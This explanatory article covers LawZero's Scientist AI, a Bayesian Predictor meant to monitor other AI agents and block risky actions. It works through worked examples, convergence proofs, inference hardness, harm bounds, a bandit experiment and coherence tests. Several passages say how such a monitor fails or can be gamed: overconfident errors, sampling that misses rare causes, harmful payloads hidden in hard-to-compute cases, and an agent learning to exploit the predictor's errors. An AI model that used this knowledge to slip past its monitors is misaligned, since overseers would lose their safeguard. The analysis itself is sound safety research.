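# Testing whether an AI's probability estimates are coherent, calibrated and close to the Bayesian ideal

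## Scientist AI, its Bayesian ideal, and the properties that tests measure

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an artificial intelligence that answers questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It is being developed by LawZero, a non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is concerned that current systems, which learn to imitate and please people, may also pick up goals that nobody intended. The central part of Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05.

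LawZero's first planned use for the Predictor is monitoring other AI systems. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI would evaluate the actions of systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and block the action if the risk crosses a threshold. Safety then depends on how good that estimate is. If the network returns 0.1% where an ideal reasoner with the same information would return 10%, the harmful action may go ahead. LawZero's ideal reasoner is Bayesian, and no real network will match it exactly, so it matters whether the gap between a given network and the ideal can be measured.

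### A small Bayesian update

Suppose an AI agent asks to run a script that deletes old backups from a company's server. Harm here means that the company loses data it needs. The probability of harm depends a good deal on whether an intruder has hijacked the account that sent the request. The company cannot see this directly and has to infer it. An unobserved fact like this, which helps explain what people observe, is called a latent variable.

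Suppose that 1% of such requests come from hijacked accounts, and that the script destroys needed data half the time when the account is hijacked and 0.2% of the time when it is not. The prior, which is the probability of harm before looking at the particular request, is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.7%.

Suppose we learn that the request arrived at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar network, as do 60% of hijacked requests and 3% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are hijacked and 60 of those fit the pattern, while 9,900 are ordinary and 297 of those fit it. So 60 of the 357 matching requests are hijacked, which is 16.8%. If the hour and the network matter only as signs of hijacking, the probability of harm is now 0.168 × 0.5 + 0.832 × 0.002, or about 8.6%. This is the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence.

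Much of the work on these tests uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), instead of probabilities. On this scale a Bayesian update is an addition. The 3 a.m. request is twenty times as likely from a hijacked account as from an ordinary one, so it adds ln 20, about 3.0, to the log-odds of hijacking and raises them from −4.6 to −1.6. The scale also makes differences between small probabilities easier to see. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives the example that going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. Near 50%, a change of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

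Scientist AI applies the same arithmetic on a much larger scale. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start from a prior $P_0$ over causal models of the world, such as one that favours models with shorter descriptions. They condition this prior on a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations to get the Bayesian posterior, $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$. The training objective reaches its minimum only when the Predictor reproduces this posterior.

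Preparing the dataset involves separating facts from claims. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. For example, a Flat Earth Society web page saying that the Earth is flat goes in as the fact that the Society said so, and the shape of the Earth remains a latent variable for the Predictor to infer. This is meant to make a question about harm refer to the world rather than to what people would write about it.

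### The guardrail rule

A guardrail is a rule that blocks an output or action when its estimated harm is too high. In Scientist AI the designers choose a harmful event H and describe it in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the Predictor for two probabilities of H, one supposing that the system releases the answer and one supposing that it abstains. Bengio and colleagues withhold the answer whenever

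$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{abstain}) \ \ge\ \alpha .$$

Here Q stands for the Predictor's probability, c for the context, logit for log-odds, and α for a threshold that the designers set. When the rise in log-odds reaches α, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number.

LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain steps will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability to the steps working and a 30% probability to releasing this figure leading to a harm on the designers' list. The system withholds the answer. LawZero does not give the probability of harm if the system abstains, but if it were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by roughly forty, a rise of about 3.7 in log-odds.

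The rule depends on the difference between two log-odds, so a dangerous situation alone does not stop the system from answering. If H has a 30% chance whether or not the answer is released, releasing it adds no risk. An error that shifts both log-odds by the same amount also cancels out. The main danger is an error that lowers the estimate for release but not the estimate for abstention.

The rule also rests on the assumption that abstaining is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a question-answering service but less so for a system steering a vehicle, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail over an agent's actions needs some conservative default. Many releases that each meet the limit α could still add up to a large risk, so they set a separate ceiling for the whole deployment.

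### The compute gap and the data gap

The Predictor's answer (Q), the Bayesian posterior ($P_n$) and the truth are easy to confuse. The posterior follows exactly from the prior and the dataset. Bengio and colleagues represent the truth by $P^*$, the unknown distribution that governs the world and the data collected from it.

In the backup script example, the posterior probability of harm was 8.6%. Suppose the Predictor, with its limited size and training, returns 3%. Suppose also that requests of this kind actually cause harm 20% of the time, because intruders have adopted a method that appeared after the dataset was closed. The compute gap is the difference between the Predictor's answer and the posterior (3% versus 8.6%), caused by limited computation. The data gap is the difference between the posterior and the truth (8.6% versus 20%), caused by limited data, a poor prior or a wrong class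 of models.

Each has a different remedy. More training can bring the Predictor closer to 8.6%, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the compute gap closes in the limit of unlimited computation. More training does not address the 20%, because 8.6% is the target. Only new data or better assumptions would change that target. They call the Predictor "honest" in the sense that it approximates the posterior without any stake in the consequences, and they acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken.

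The gaps can also offset each other. A Predictor that overestimated hijacking and returned 20% would match the truth by luck, even though both gaps were large. A record of outcomes shows only the combined error. To measure the compute gap alone, someone has to compute the posterior, which is feasible for a toy problem like the backup script but not for a prior over all causal models of the world.

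### Direct and averaged answers

The Predictor can answer a question directly, by returning a probability from its network, or it can work through latent statements with the help of a second trained component, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, such as "an intruder has hijacked this account". The Predictor then estimates the probability of each statement and the probability of harm if it is true, and the system averages over the statements. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to quick intuition and the averaged one to slow, explicit reasoning. They give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a glance at the conjecture.

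For the exact posterior the route makes no difference. The law of total probability guarantees that averaging over the states z of any latent variable, whichever one the Explainer picks, gives back the direct probability of an event X:

$$\sum_z P(X \mid z)\,P(z) = P(X).$$

A trained network has no such guarantee, because it computes P(X), P(z) and P(X | z) in separate evaluations and nothing in its construction forces them to be consistent. The training objective penalises inconsistencies among the probabilities of latent statements, but Bengio and colleagues concede that in practice the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. Sampling adds a further discrepancy, because there are far too many possible latent statements to sum over, so the system averages over a few drawn at random.

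The disagreement can change what the guardrail does. Suppose the Predictor's direct answer for the probability of data loss if the backup script runs is 3%, while its own figures for hijacking and its effects average out to 8.6%. Suppose it also puts the probability of data loss at 0.5% if the script does not run, since an intruder might find another way. With a threshold of 2.3, a tenfold rise in the odds, the direct answer gives about a sixfold rise, so the guardrail lets the script run. The averaged answer gives nearly a nineteenfold rise, so the guardrail stops it. Averaging is safer in this case, but not in general, because every number in the average comes from the same imperfect network.

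### Coherence and calibration

Probabilities are coherent when they jointly obey the laws of probability: 30% for rain tomorrow and 70% for no rain are coherent, and 30% and 80% are not. A consistency check is a test that asks related questions separately and measures whether the answers fit together. Asking a system about rain in one conversation and about a dry day in another, then adding the two answers, is a simple one. (What a failed check implies, including the chance for a bettor to exploit it, needs its own discussion.)

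Potash turned the two routes just described into a consistency check. The test queries a language model for P(X), P(z) and P(X | z) in separate calls, so that no answer can influence another, then subtracts the log-odds of the averaged answer from the log-odds of the direct answer. A coherent system would score zero, while the result for the backup script would be −1.1.

A nonzero score may come from rewording noise, which is variation in the answer to a question when only its wording changes. For example, "What is the probability of rain?" might yield 30% and "How likely is rain?" 36%. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the discrepancy is +0.3, −0.3 and 0, the answers are unstable, and averaging over wordings would remove most of the discrepancy. If it is +0.3 every time, the system's judgments really conflict, and asking again will not help.

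A forecaster is calibrated when the events they assign probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For instance, it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Neither property implies the other. For example, a forecaster might cover 100 days, half of them humid and half clear, and answer two questions each morning.

| Kind of day | Days | Days with rain | Answer to "Will it rain?" | Answer to "Will it stay dry?" | Sum of answers |
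|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humid | 50 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Clear | 50 | 10 | 30% | 80% | 110% |

Every forecast is calibrated. It rained on 30 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast of rain. It stayed dry on 30 of the 50 days with a 60% forecast of dry weather, and on 40 of the 50 days with an 80% forecast. Yet each day's forecasts of rain and dry weather add up to 90% or 110% instead of 100%, because the forecaster considered humidity when forecasting dry weather but not when forecasting rain.

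A second forecaster in the same place announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of dry weather every morning. These forecasts are coherent but badly miscalibrated, since it rains on only 30% of days. A forecaster who announced 30% and 70% every morning would be both coherent and calibrated, but would ignore the difference between humid and clear days, which a Bayesian with access to the humidity readings would use. So a forecaster can be coherent and calibrated and still have a compute gap.

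### The state of prototypes

LawZero does not appear to have reported a trained Scientist AI Predictor as of early December 2026. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described work under way in March, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues is theoretical. It sets out requirements for preparing the dataset but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical validation to future work. The Canadian and German governments have since backed LawZero with 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's article *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

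Most of the evidence on coherence and calibration therefore comes from ordinary language models, which differ from the Predictor. A language model's built-in probabilities are about which words come next. As LawZero notes, they are not probabilities that the input is true, so experimenters usually ask the model to state a probability in its answer. Bengio and colleagues also specify that developers should not initialise the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, because their guarantees assume a network that has learned only from the prepared dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues start theirs from random values. A language model's failure on a consistency check is thus weak evidence about how a Predictor would do, although the same check could be run on both. Bengio and colleagues do allow for an intermediate experiment, in which developers would fine-tune a pre-trained language model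 on the prepared data with the Scientist AI objective and see whether its reasoning becomes more accurate and its behaviour safer.

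## What the published guarantees say about a predictor with finite compute

There is no trained Predictor to examine, so the case for its accuracy is a mathematical argument. Bengio and colleagues combine a requirement on the training objective, an assumption about the result of training, and a short proof. Their conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, which describes what happens as training compute grows without limit.

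### From the training objective to epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues require that only the Bayesian posterior minimises the training objective, J, but this doesn't limit how far from the posterior a training run may end up. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the posterior, and training may stall before reaching the best network of that size. J is also an average over training queries, so it can be low even if the network makes large errors on queries that training rarely covers.

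Assumption 4.13 in their paper fills this gap. Let $\lambda_n$ be the distribution of queries that the deployed system receives, and let $Q_t$ be the Predictor after an amount t of training. Bengio and colleagues assume that there is a tolerance $\delta_t$, itself shrinking to zero, for which

$$\lambda_n\big(|Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty .$$

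Here y is the statement and x is its context. With enough training, the Predictor gets arbitrarily close to the posterior on all deployment queries except a share that shrinks to zero.

From this they derive epistemic caution, LawZero's term for rarely being confident where the posterior is not. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if the Predictor answers below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ. Training produces epistemic caution if the share of failures goes to zero for every ρ.

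The proof is short. In any failure, the answer and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. Once training has brought the tolerance $\delta_t$ below ρ/2, they therefore also differ by more than $\delta_t$ in every failure. By assumption, the share of cases with a difference that large goes to zero, so the share of failures does too.

This proof does not depend on causal models, the dataset or the training objective, so it would also work for a network that converged to any fixed table of numbers, sensible or not. Epistemic caution is therefore just the convergence assumption applied to confident answers, and someone who doubts that assumption has no additional reason to expect caution.

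Bengio and colleagues offer some support for the assumption. The posterior is defined for every query, including queries about situations nobody has observed, so more computation can bring the network closer to it without more data. They describe this as turning the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem. This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where correct answers exist only for collected examples. But optimisation can also be hard, and they do not estimate how fast the error would fall.

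The strength of a claim about caution depends on which values of ρ it covers. In the backup script example, the Predictor returned 3% where the posterior was 8.6%. This is a failure at ρ = 0.08, because 8.6% is above 8% and 3% is below 4%, but not at ρ = 0.02, because 3% is not below 1%. Any answer that is less than half the posterior is a failure at some level. A result for one level alone is much weaker than a result for every level. At ρ = 0.02, for example, an answer of 1.5% where the posterior is 90% does not count as a failure, because 1.5% is not below 1%.

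### One failure in ten thousand queries

For a Predictor with a finite amount of training, Bengio and colleagues define a version of caution that allows a share ε of failures. With ρ = 0.02, a failure on a question about harm is an answer below 1% when the posterior exceeds 2%. If 1 in 10,000 queries fails, a service that handles ten million queries a day has 1,000 failures a day.

Some of these failures would be harmless, such as an answer of 0.9% where the posterior is 2.1%. Others could be as serious as an answer of 0.5% where the posterior is 80%, since the definition puts no limit on the size of a failure. (The count also includes the opposite error, an answer above 99% where the posterior is below 98%.) The failures can also be concentrated in one kind of query, which an average over all queries would not show. If only 20,000 of the ten million queries concern dangerous requests and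 all the failures are among them, the Predictor fails on 5% of the queries the guardrail is meant for.

More training should reduce the number of failures, but Assumption 4.13 gives no rate, so it could hold in either of two very different cases. If each tenfold increase in compute cut failures tenfold, going from 1,000 failures a day to one would take a thousand times the compute. If each tenfold increase only halved failures, the same improvement would take about ten halvings, and so about ten billion times the compute.

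Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory failing under conditions nobody had tested. Their accuracy claims do not cover finite-sample and finite-compute corrections, and they leave the size of the computational uncertainty to future work.

They also exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions and excludes "one-off honest mistakes". The paper's main safety theorem, which bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, concerns errors that line up across many queries to cause harm. All 1,000 daily failures in the example could be honest mistakes, and one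 of them could still cause a company to lose its backups.

Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result for readers who doubt that theorem. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one whose guardrail uses the posterior itself. This result holds only in the limit and depends on the same convergence.

### The cost of Bayesian inference

Results from computational complexity suggest that convergence could take a lot of computation. These results concern Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. The backup script example is a small Bayesian network in which hijacking is a cause of both the 3 a.m. request and the data loss.

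In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating them is too. A method that did either quickly on every network could also solve every problem in the class NP quickly, including many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this has not been proved.

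Computing a probability exactly can be at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in NP that asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables makes a given formula true. If each variable is set by a fair coin toss, the probability that the formula is true is the number of settings that make it true divided by $2^n$. This probability is above zero exactly when such a setting exists, so computing it exactly would also solve the satisfiability problem.

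An approximate answer does not settle it directly, because one solution among $2^n$ settings gives a probability very close to zero. Conditioning on evidence can magnify the difference. Add one coin for harm and ten spare coins, and suppose that an alarm sounds in exactly two cases:

- The harm coin shows heads and the formula comes out true.
- The harm coin shows tails, and all the formula coins and all ten spare coins show heads.

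Suppose we learn that the alarm has sounded. If the formula has no solution, the probability of harm is zero. If it has at least one, the probability of harm is at least 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. A method that was always within 49 percentage points of the right answer would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. Simulating the coins and waiting for the alarm does not help much, because with 40 variables and a single solution, the alarm sounds about once in two trillion runs.

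Training a network in advance does not obviously avoid the problem. If moderately sized networks could answer all such questions as the puzzles grew, every problem in NP would have compact circuits, which most computer scientists also consider unlikely.

These are worst-case results about how computing time grows with the size of the problem. If P and NP differ, they rule out a general method that is fast and accurate on every query, but typical queries could still be easy. When the variables form a tree, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, and the backup script needs only a line of arithmetic. Whether the queries in a particular deployment are easy has to be determined empirically. The results do not contradict Assumption 4.13, which allows unlimited training and ignores a vanishing share of queries.

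Some questions about harm are likely to be hard to compute. Suppose an agent asks to run a program with an encrypted payload that only one key turns into working code. The Bayesian posterior has no computational limits and gives probability 0 or 1 to anything the evidence logically settles, so it would reflect what the payload does. A real Predictor cannot try every key. Bengio and colleagues accept that working out what follows from the data can take a lot of computation, and they do not assume that the Predictor will manage it. An answer of 20% might be the best possible with limited computation, even if the posterior is close to 100%. A person who wants to hide a harmful payload also has a reason to choose a hard case.

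### Margins and abstention

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact inference is intractable and data are finite. They say that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory and that the Explainer reduces error when the system answers a query. They also recommend safety margins, and abstaining when uncertainty is large.

A margin can account for the Predictor's error on most queries. Suppose the Predictor's answer is within δ, here half a percentage point, of the posterior on all but a small share of queries, and a company wants to allow an action only if the posterior probability of harm is below 2%. The company can require an answer below 1.5%, which ensures that the posterior is below 2% except on that small share of queries.

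Bengio and colleagues say that compute controls δ, but they give no way to measure it, and they list an explicit estimator of the error as future work. If δ were three percentage points, even an answer of zero would not show that the posterior is below 2%, so a company that applied the margin properly would have to block everything.

A margin in percentage points is also poorly suited to a guardrail that compares log-odds. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.9% if the script runs and 0.01% if it does not, about a ninetyfold rise in the odds. A guardrail that blocks at a tenfold rise should stop the script. If the Predictor outputs 0.05% instead of 0.9%, it is off by less than one percentage point, but the estimated rise is only fivefold and the script runs. For rare harms, the error has to be small compared with the probabilities.

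The system needs some sign that the Predictor is unsure in order to abstain, and a single probability does not provide one. An answer of 0.5% could reflect a thorough weighing of the evidence or a failure to consider an intruder. Bengio and colleagues suggest an approach that might help, in which the Predictor assigns a probability to a statement such as "the posterior probability of data loss is below 2%". This is a mathematical claim, which the prior and dataset make either true or false. An answer of 60% would indicate considerable computational uncertainty, and the system could then abstain. However, both answers come from the same network, so a Predictor that overlooks the intruder may do so in both. Its accuracy on such statements also depends on the same convergence assumption.

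Averaging over the Explainer's statements can also miss rare causes of harm. Before considering the hour of the request, the chance of hijacking is 1% and the chance of data loss is about 0.7%. Suppose the system draws the truth of "an intruder has hijacked this account" at random 20 times and averages the resulting probabilities of data loss. There is an 82% chance that it never draws a hijacked account, in which case it reports 0.2%. The system could weigh both possibilities directly if there were only one latent statement, but with thousands of relevant statements it has to sample, and it may miss the rare combinations that matter for harm.

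These measures would be reasonable if someone had already measured the Predictor's error on the relevant kind of query, but they do not provide that measurement.

### Bounds on the true probability of harm

Earlier work addresses the data gap, the distance between the posterior and the truth. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for upper limits on the probability of harm under the true but unknown theory of the world. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. A vote can go wrong if that person is in the minority. Listening to the most worried member is safe but extremely cautious, so Bengio and colleagues take account of how plausible each member's theory is.

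Suppose that four theories about the backup script remain in play.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine clean-up | 69% | 0.2% | 0.0014 |
| Careless operator | 25% | 4% | 0.0100 |
| Known type of intruder | 5% | 50% | 0.0250 |
| New type of malware | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, about 4.5%. The cautious rule picks the theory with the largest product, here the known type of intruder, and uses its 50% as the estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm if any of the first three theories is correct, but too low if the malware theory is correct.

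Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures eventually stop when the data are i.i.d., meaning that the observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory, which has the highest posterior probability after some number N of observations. From then on, a rival theory can have a larger product of posterior probability and probability of harm only if harm is more probable under it than under the true theory. The cautious estimate is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm.

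The theorem establishes that N exists but not how large it is, and no one can tell from the data whether N has passed. The size of N depends partly on how different the theories' predictions are. If a coin is fair and the rival theory gives it a 60% chance of heads, each toss shifts the log-odds towards the truth by about 0.02 on average. If the prior favours the rival by 1,000 to one, it takes about 340 tosses on average for the two theories to become equally probable. Theories that differ only in their predictions about rare events take far longer to tell apart.

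Real-world data are rarely i.i.d., since conditions change and an agent's own actions affect what it observes. For this case the paper proves a weaker guarantee: for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. The paper compares the inverse of this posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the share had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, a buyer who waited for that rise and then sold would make money on average, which contradicts the premise.

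A guardrail can therefore use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still reasonably plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the guardrail's threshold in the 2026 paper.) In the table, α = 0.1 keeps the first two theories and gives an estimate of 4%. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the known type of intruder and gives 50%, while 0.005 adds the malware theory and gives 90%. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is not too low at any time or in any context.

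The condition on α is demanding because the prior probability of the true theory is unknown and, under a prior that favours short descriptions, may be tiny. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and its prior probability is $2^{-100}$, then for δ = 5% the guardrail must use an α below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. The guardrail would then have to consider extremely implausible theories, at least one of which would probably predict disaster from almost any action. The paper lists limits on overcaution among its open questions.

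### When the true theory is missing

All these bounds require realizability, which means that the true theory is among those the system considers and has a prior probability above zero. The 2024 paper gives a simple example of what happens without it. A coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories, say a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each wrong theory. After 1,000 tosses, getting 30 more heads than tails is unremarkable, yet it gives odds of about 190,000 to one in favour of the 60% theory.

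In less evenly balanced cases, the posterior settles on the available theories closest to the truth, measured by how well they predict the data overall. This may not help a guardrail much, because a theory can predict everyday events very well and still be badly wrong about a harm that hardly appears in the data.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also require realizability, meaning that the class of models they consider contains a correct causal model. They argue that this is plausible because their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. This is a fair answer to the worry that the truth cannot be expressed, but a long theory would still have a low prior probability. Realizability also has no bearing on the compute gap, because a Predictor can be far from the posterior whether or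 not the true theory is in the class.

Even when the true theory is present, the data may not single it out. The 2024 paper considers one theory in which H means that harm has occurred and another in which H means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so more data doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. A guardrail with a small enough α would take both into account. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could then try to avoid tampering for the first time.

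### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small simulated bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among ten options, or arms, for up to 25 turns. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and random noise with a variance of 1 is added each time. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists serves as a theory, and all are equally likely at the start.

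If a reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward that the best arm can be expected to have, so the most lucrative arms are also the most dangerous. The authors intended this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, each of which blocked any action whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a threshold C:

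- One used the cautious theory from the i.i.d. result, although the data in the game are not i.i.d.
- One used the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories, with various values of α.
- One used the ordinary Bayesian average over all theories.
- One cheated by using the true theory.

The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths when C was small enough, but many at C = 0.1. A limit of 10% per action permits a lot of risk over an episode, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of ending in an explosion. The Bayesian average had no deaths at small C and many at larger values, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

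Results for the plausible-theories guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. In between, it performed much like the Bayesian average, sometimes a little better or worse. The guardrail based on the i.i.d. result was about as conservative as the plausible-theories guardrail with a low α. So the guardrails backed by a theorem did not clearly outperform the simple average in this game, except by blocking most actions.

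A separate experiment without blocking or deaths measured how often the plausible-theories estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives a guarantee only when α is below 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. For larger values, the estimate was still high enough far more often than the theorem required. But for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overall rate was good because of the less dangerous actions. An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could likewise hide failures concentrated in the more dangerous ones.

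Limited compute caused no error in this experiment, because a computer can update 1,024 theories one by one. Bengio and colleagues describe the experiments in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as toy settings that allow exact Bayesian calculations. A network that had to approximate the posterior would find the cautious bound harder to estimate than the ordinary average. If it mistook a theory's posterior probability of 0.05% for zero, the average would change by at most 0.05 percentage points, but the cautious bound could lose the one theory that correctly predicted an explosion. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. They leave open how to correct for a learned predictor's errors and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit those errors.

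## What passing or failing a coherence test implies

Nobody can compute the Bayesian posterior for a realistic question about harm, so nobody can measure the compute gap directly. But the posterior is always coherent, and anyone can check whether the Predictor's answers are too. The size of any violation sets a minimum on the compute gap, but the gap can be almost any size even when the answers are coherent.

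### Dutch books

The classic argument for coherence is that a forecaster with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that loses money in every outcome. Such a set is called a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 60% to each of two events that cannot both happen. The forecaster then regards $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the first event happens, and for a similar ticket on the second. A trader can therefore sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. At most one of the events happens, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least $0.20.

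If the probabilities add up to less than 100%, the trader buys instead. The weather forecaster who gave humid days a 30% chance of rain and a 60% chance of staying dry would sell both tickets for a total of $0.90, and one of them always pays $1.

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, each ticket costs its expected payout, so any combination of tickets has an expected profit of zero and cannot lose money in every outcome. The converse, that every incoherent set of prices allows a Dutch book, follows from the theory of linear programming discussed below.

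One version of the theorem concerns accuracy instead of a sure loss of money, so it is relevant even to the Predictor, which does not bet. This version uses proper scoring rules, which penalise forecasts so that a forecaster can minimise their expected penalty only by reporting their true belief. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

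The forecaster who said 60% and 60% has a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if one of the events happens and 0.72 if neither does. A forecaster who said 50% and 50% does better whatever happens, with a penalty of 0.50 in every case. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, for any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every outcome, and no coherent forecast has such an alternative.

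The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast does better than the incoherent one. Forecasts of 1% and 99% would also be coherent, but if the first event happened, their penalty would be 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent forecaster.

### A lower bound on the compute gap

Suppose the Predictor gives a 60% probability that the backup script causes data loss and, in a separate call, a 55% probability that it does not. These answers add up to 115%, but the two posterior probabilities must add up to 100%. The answers are therefore 15 percentage points too high in total, so at least one of them is too high by 7.5 points or more.

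This calculation doesn't use the prior, the dataset or the outcome, and it would give the same bound on the distance to any other coherent set of probabilities, including the true ones. That makes it easy to do, but it also means the result doesn't show which answer is wrong. For example, the 60% could be exactly right and the 55% too high by 15 points.

An inequality in the proof by Predd and colleagues extends the bound to any number of related questions. Let q be the list of the Predictor's answers, q* the nearest coherent list, and p the posterior. For squared error,

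$$\lVert p-q\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \lVert p-q^*\rVert^2 + \lVert q^*-q\rVert^2 .$$

So the answers are at least as far from the posterior as they are from the nearest coherent list. The inequality also means replacing q with q* always brings the list as a whole closer to the posterior. In *Probabilistic Logic* (1986), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar repair for expert systems, which was to move inconsistent probabilities to a nearby consistent point, perhaps adjusting some more than others.

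The repair can still make an individual answer worse. If a model gives 60% for data loss and 55% for no data loss, the nearest coherent estimates are 52.5% and 47.5%. If the posterior probability of data loss is 70%, the repair reduces the total squared error from 0.073 to 0.061 but moves the estimate for data loss further from the posterior. A guardrail that used the repaired estimate would be less cautious.

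For rare harms, the bound is more useful in log-odds. Suppose the Predictor gives data loss a probability of 0.1% and no data loss a probability of 99%. The second answer implies a 1% chance of data loss, ten times the first, yet the sum is only 0.9 percentage points short of 100%, which could be mistaken for rounding. The log-odds of a statement and its negation should add up to zero, but here they add up to −2.3. At least one answer is therefore off by about 1.16 or more in log-odds, so its odds are wrong by a factor of about 3.2 or more.

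The bound depends on the questions being exact complements. "The company loses data it needs" and "the company keeps access to all its data" are not exact complements, because both would be false if the data survived on a server that nobody could reach for a week. Probabilities of 10% and 80% for these statements could therefore be coherent. Both questions also have to supply the same information, so the tester has to ask them in separate calls.

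When a model gives different probabilities for two wordings of the same statement, the gap also sets a lower bound on its error. Both wordings have the same posterior, so if the answers are 30% and 36%, at least one is off by three points or more. Averaging over many wordings may bring the answers closer together without bringing them closer to the posterior.

### Coherent answers that are far apart

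Let H be a harmful event and z a latent statement such as "an intruder has hijacked this account". Suppose the probability of H is 0.5 if z is true and 0.0001 if z is false. Two Predictors agree on this but disagree about the probability of z.

| Question | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| H, given z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H, given not z | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| H | 0.0006 | 0.1001 |
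| not H | 0.9994 | 0.8999 |
| z and H | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| z, given H | 0.83 | 0.999 |

Both columns satisfy every law of probability, apart from rounding. For Predictor 1, the averaged probability of H is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001, which matches its direct answer of 0.0006. For Predictor 2, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.0001, which matches its direct answer of 0.1001. The two estimates of harm differ by a factor of about 167, and no coherence test can show which is closer to the posterior.

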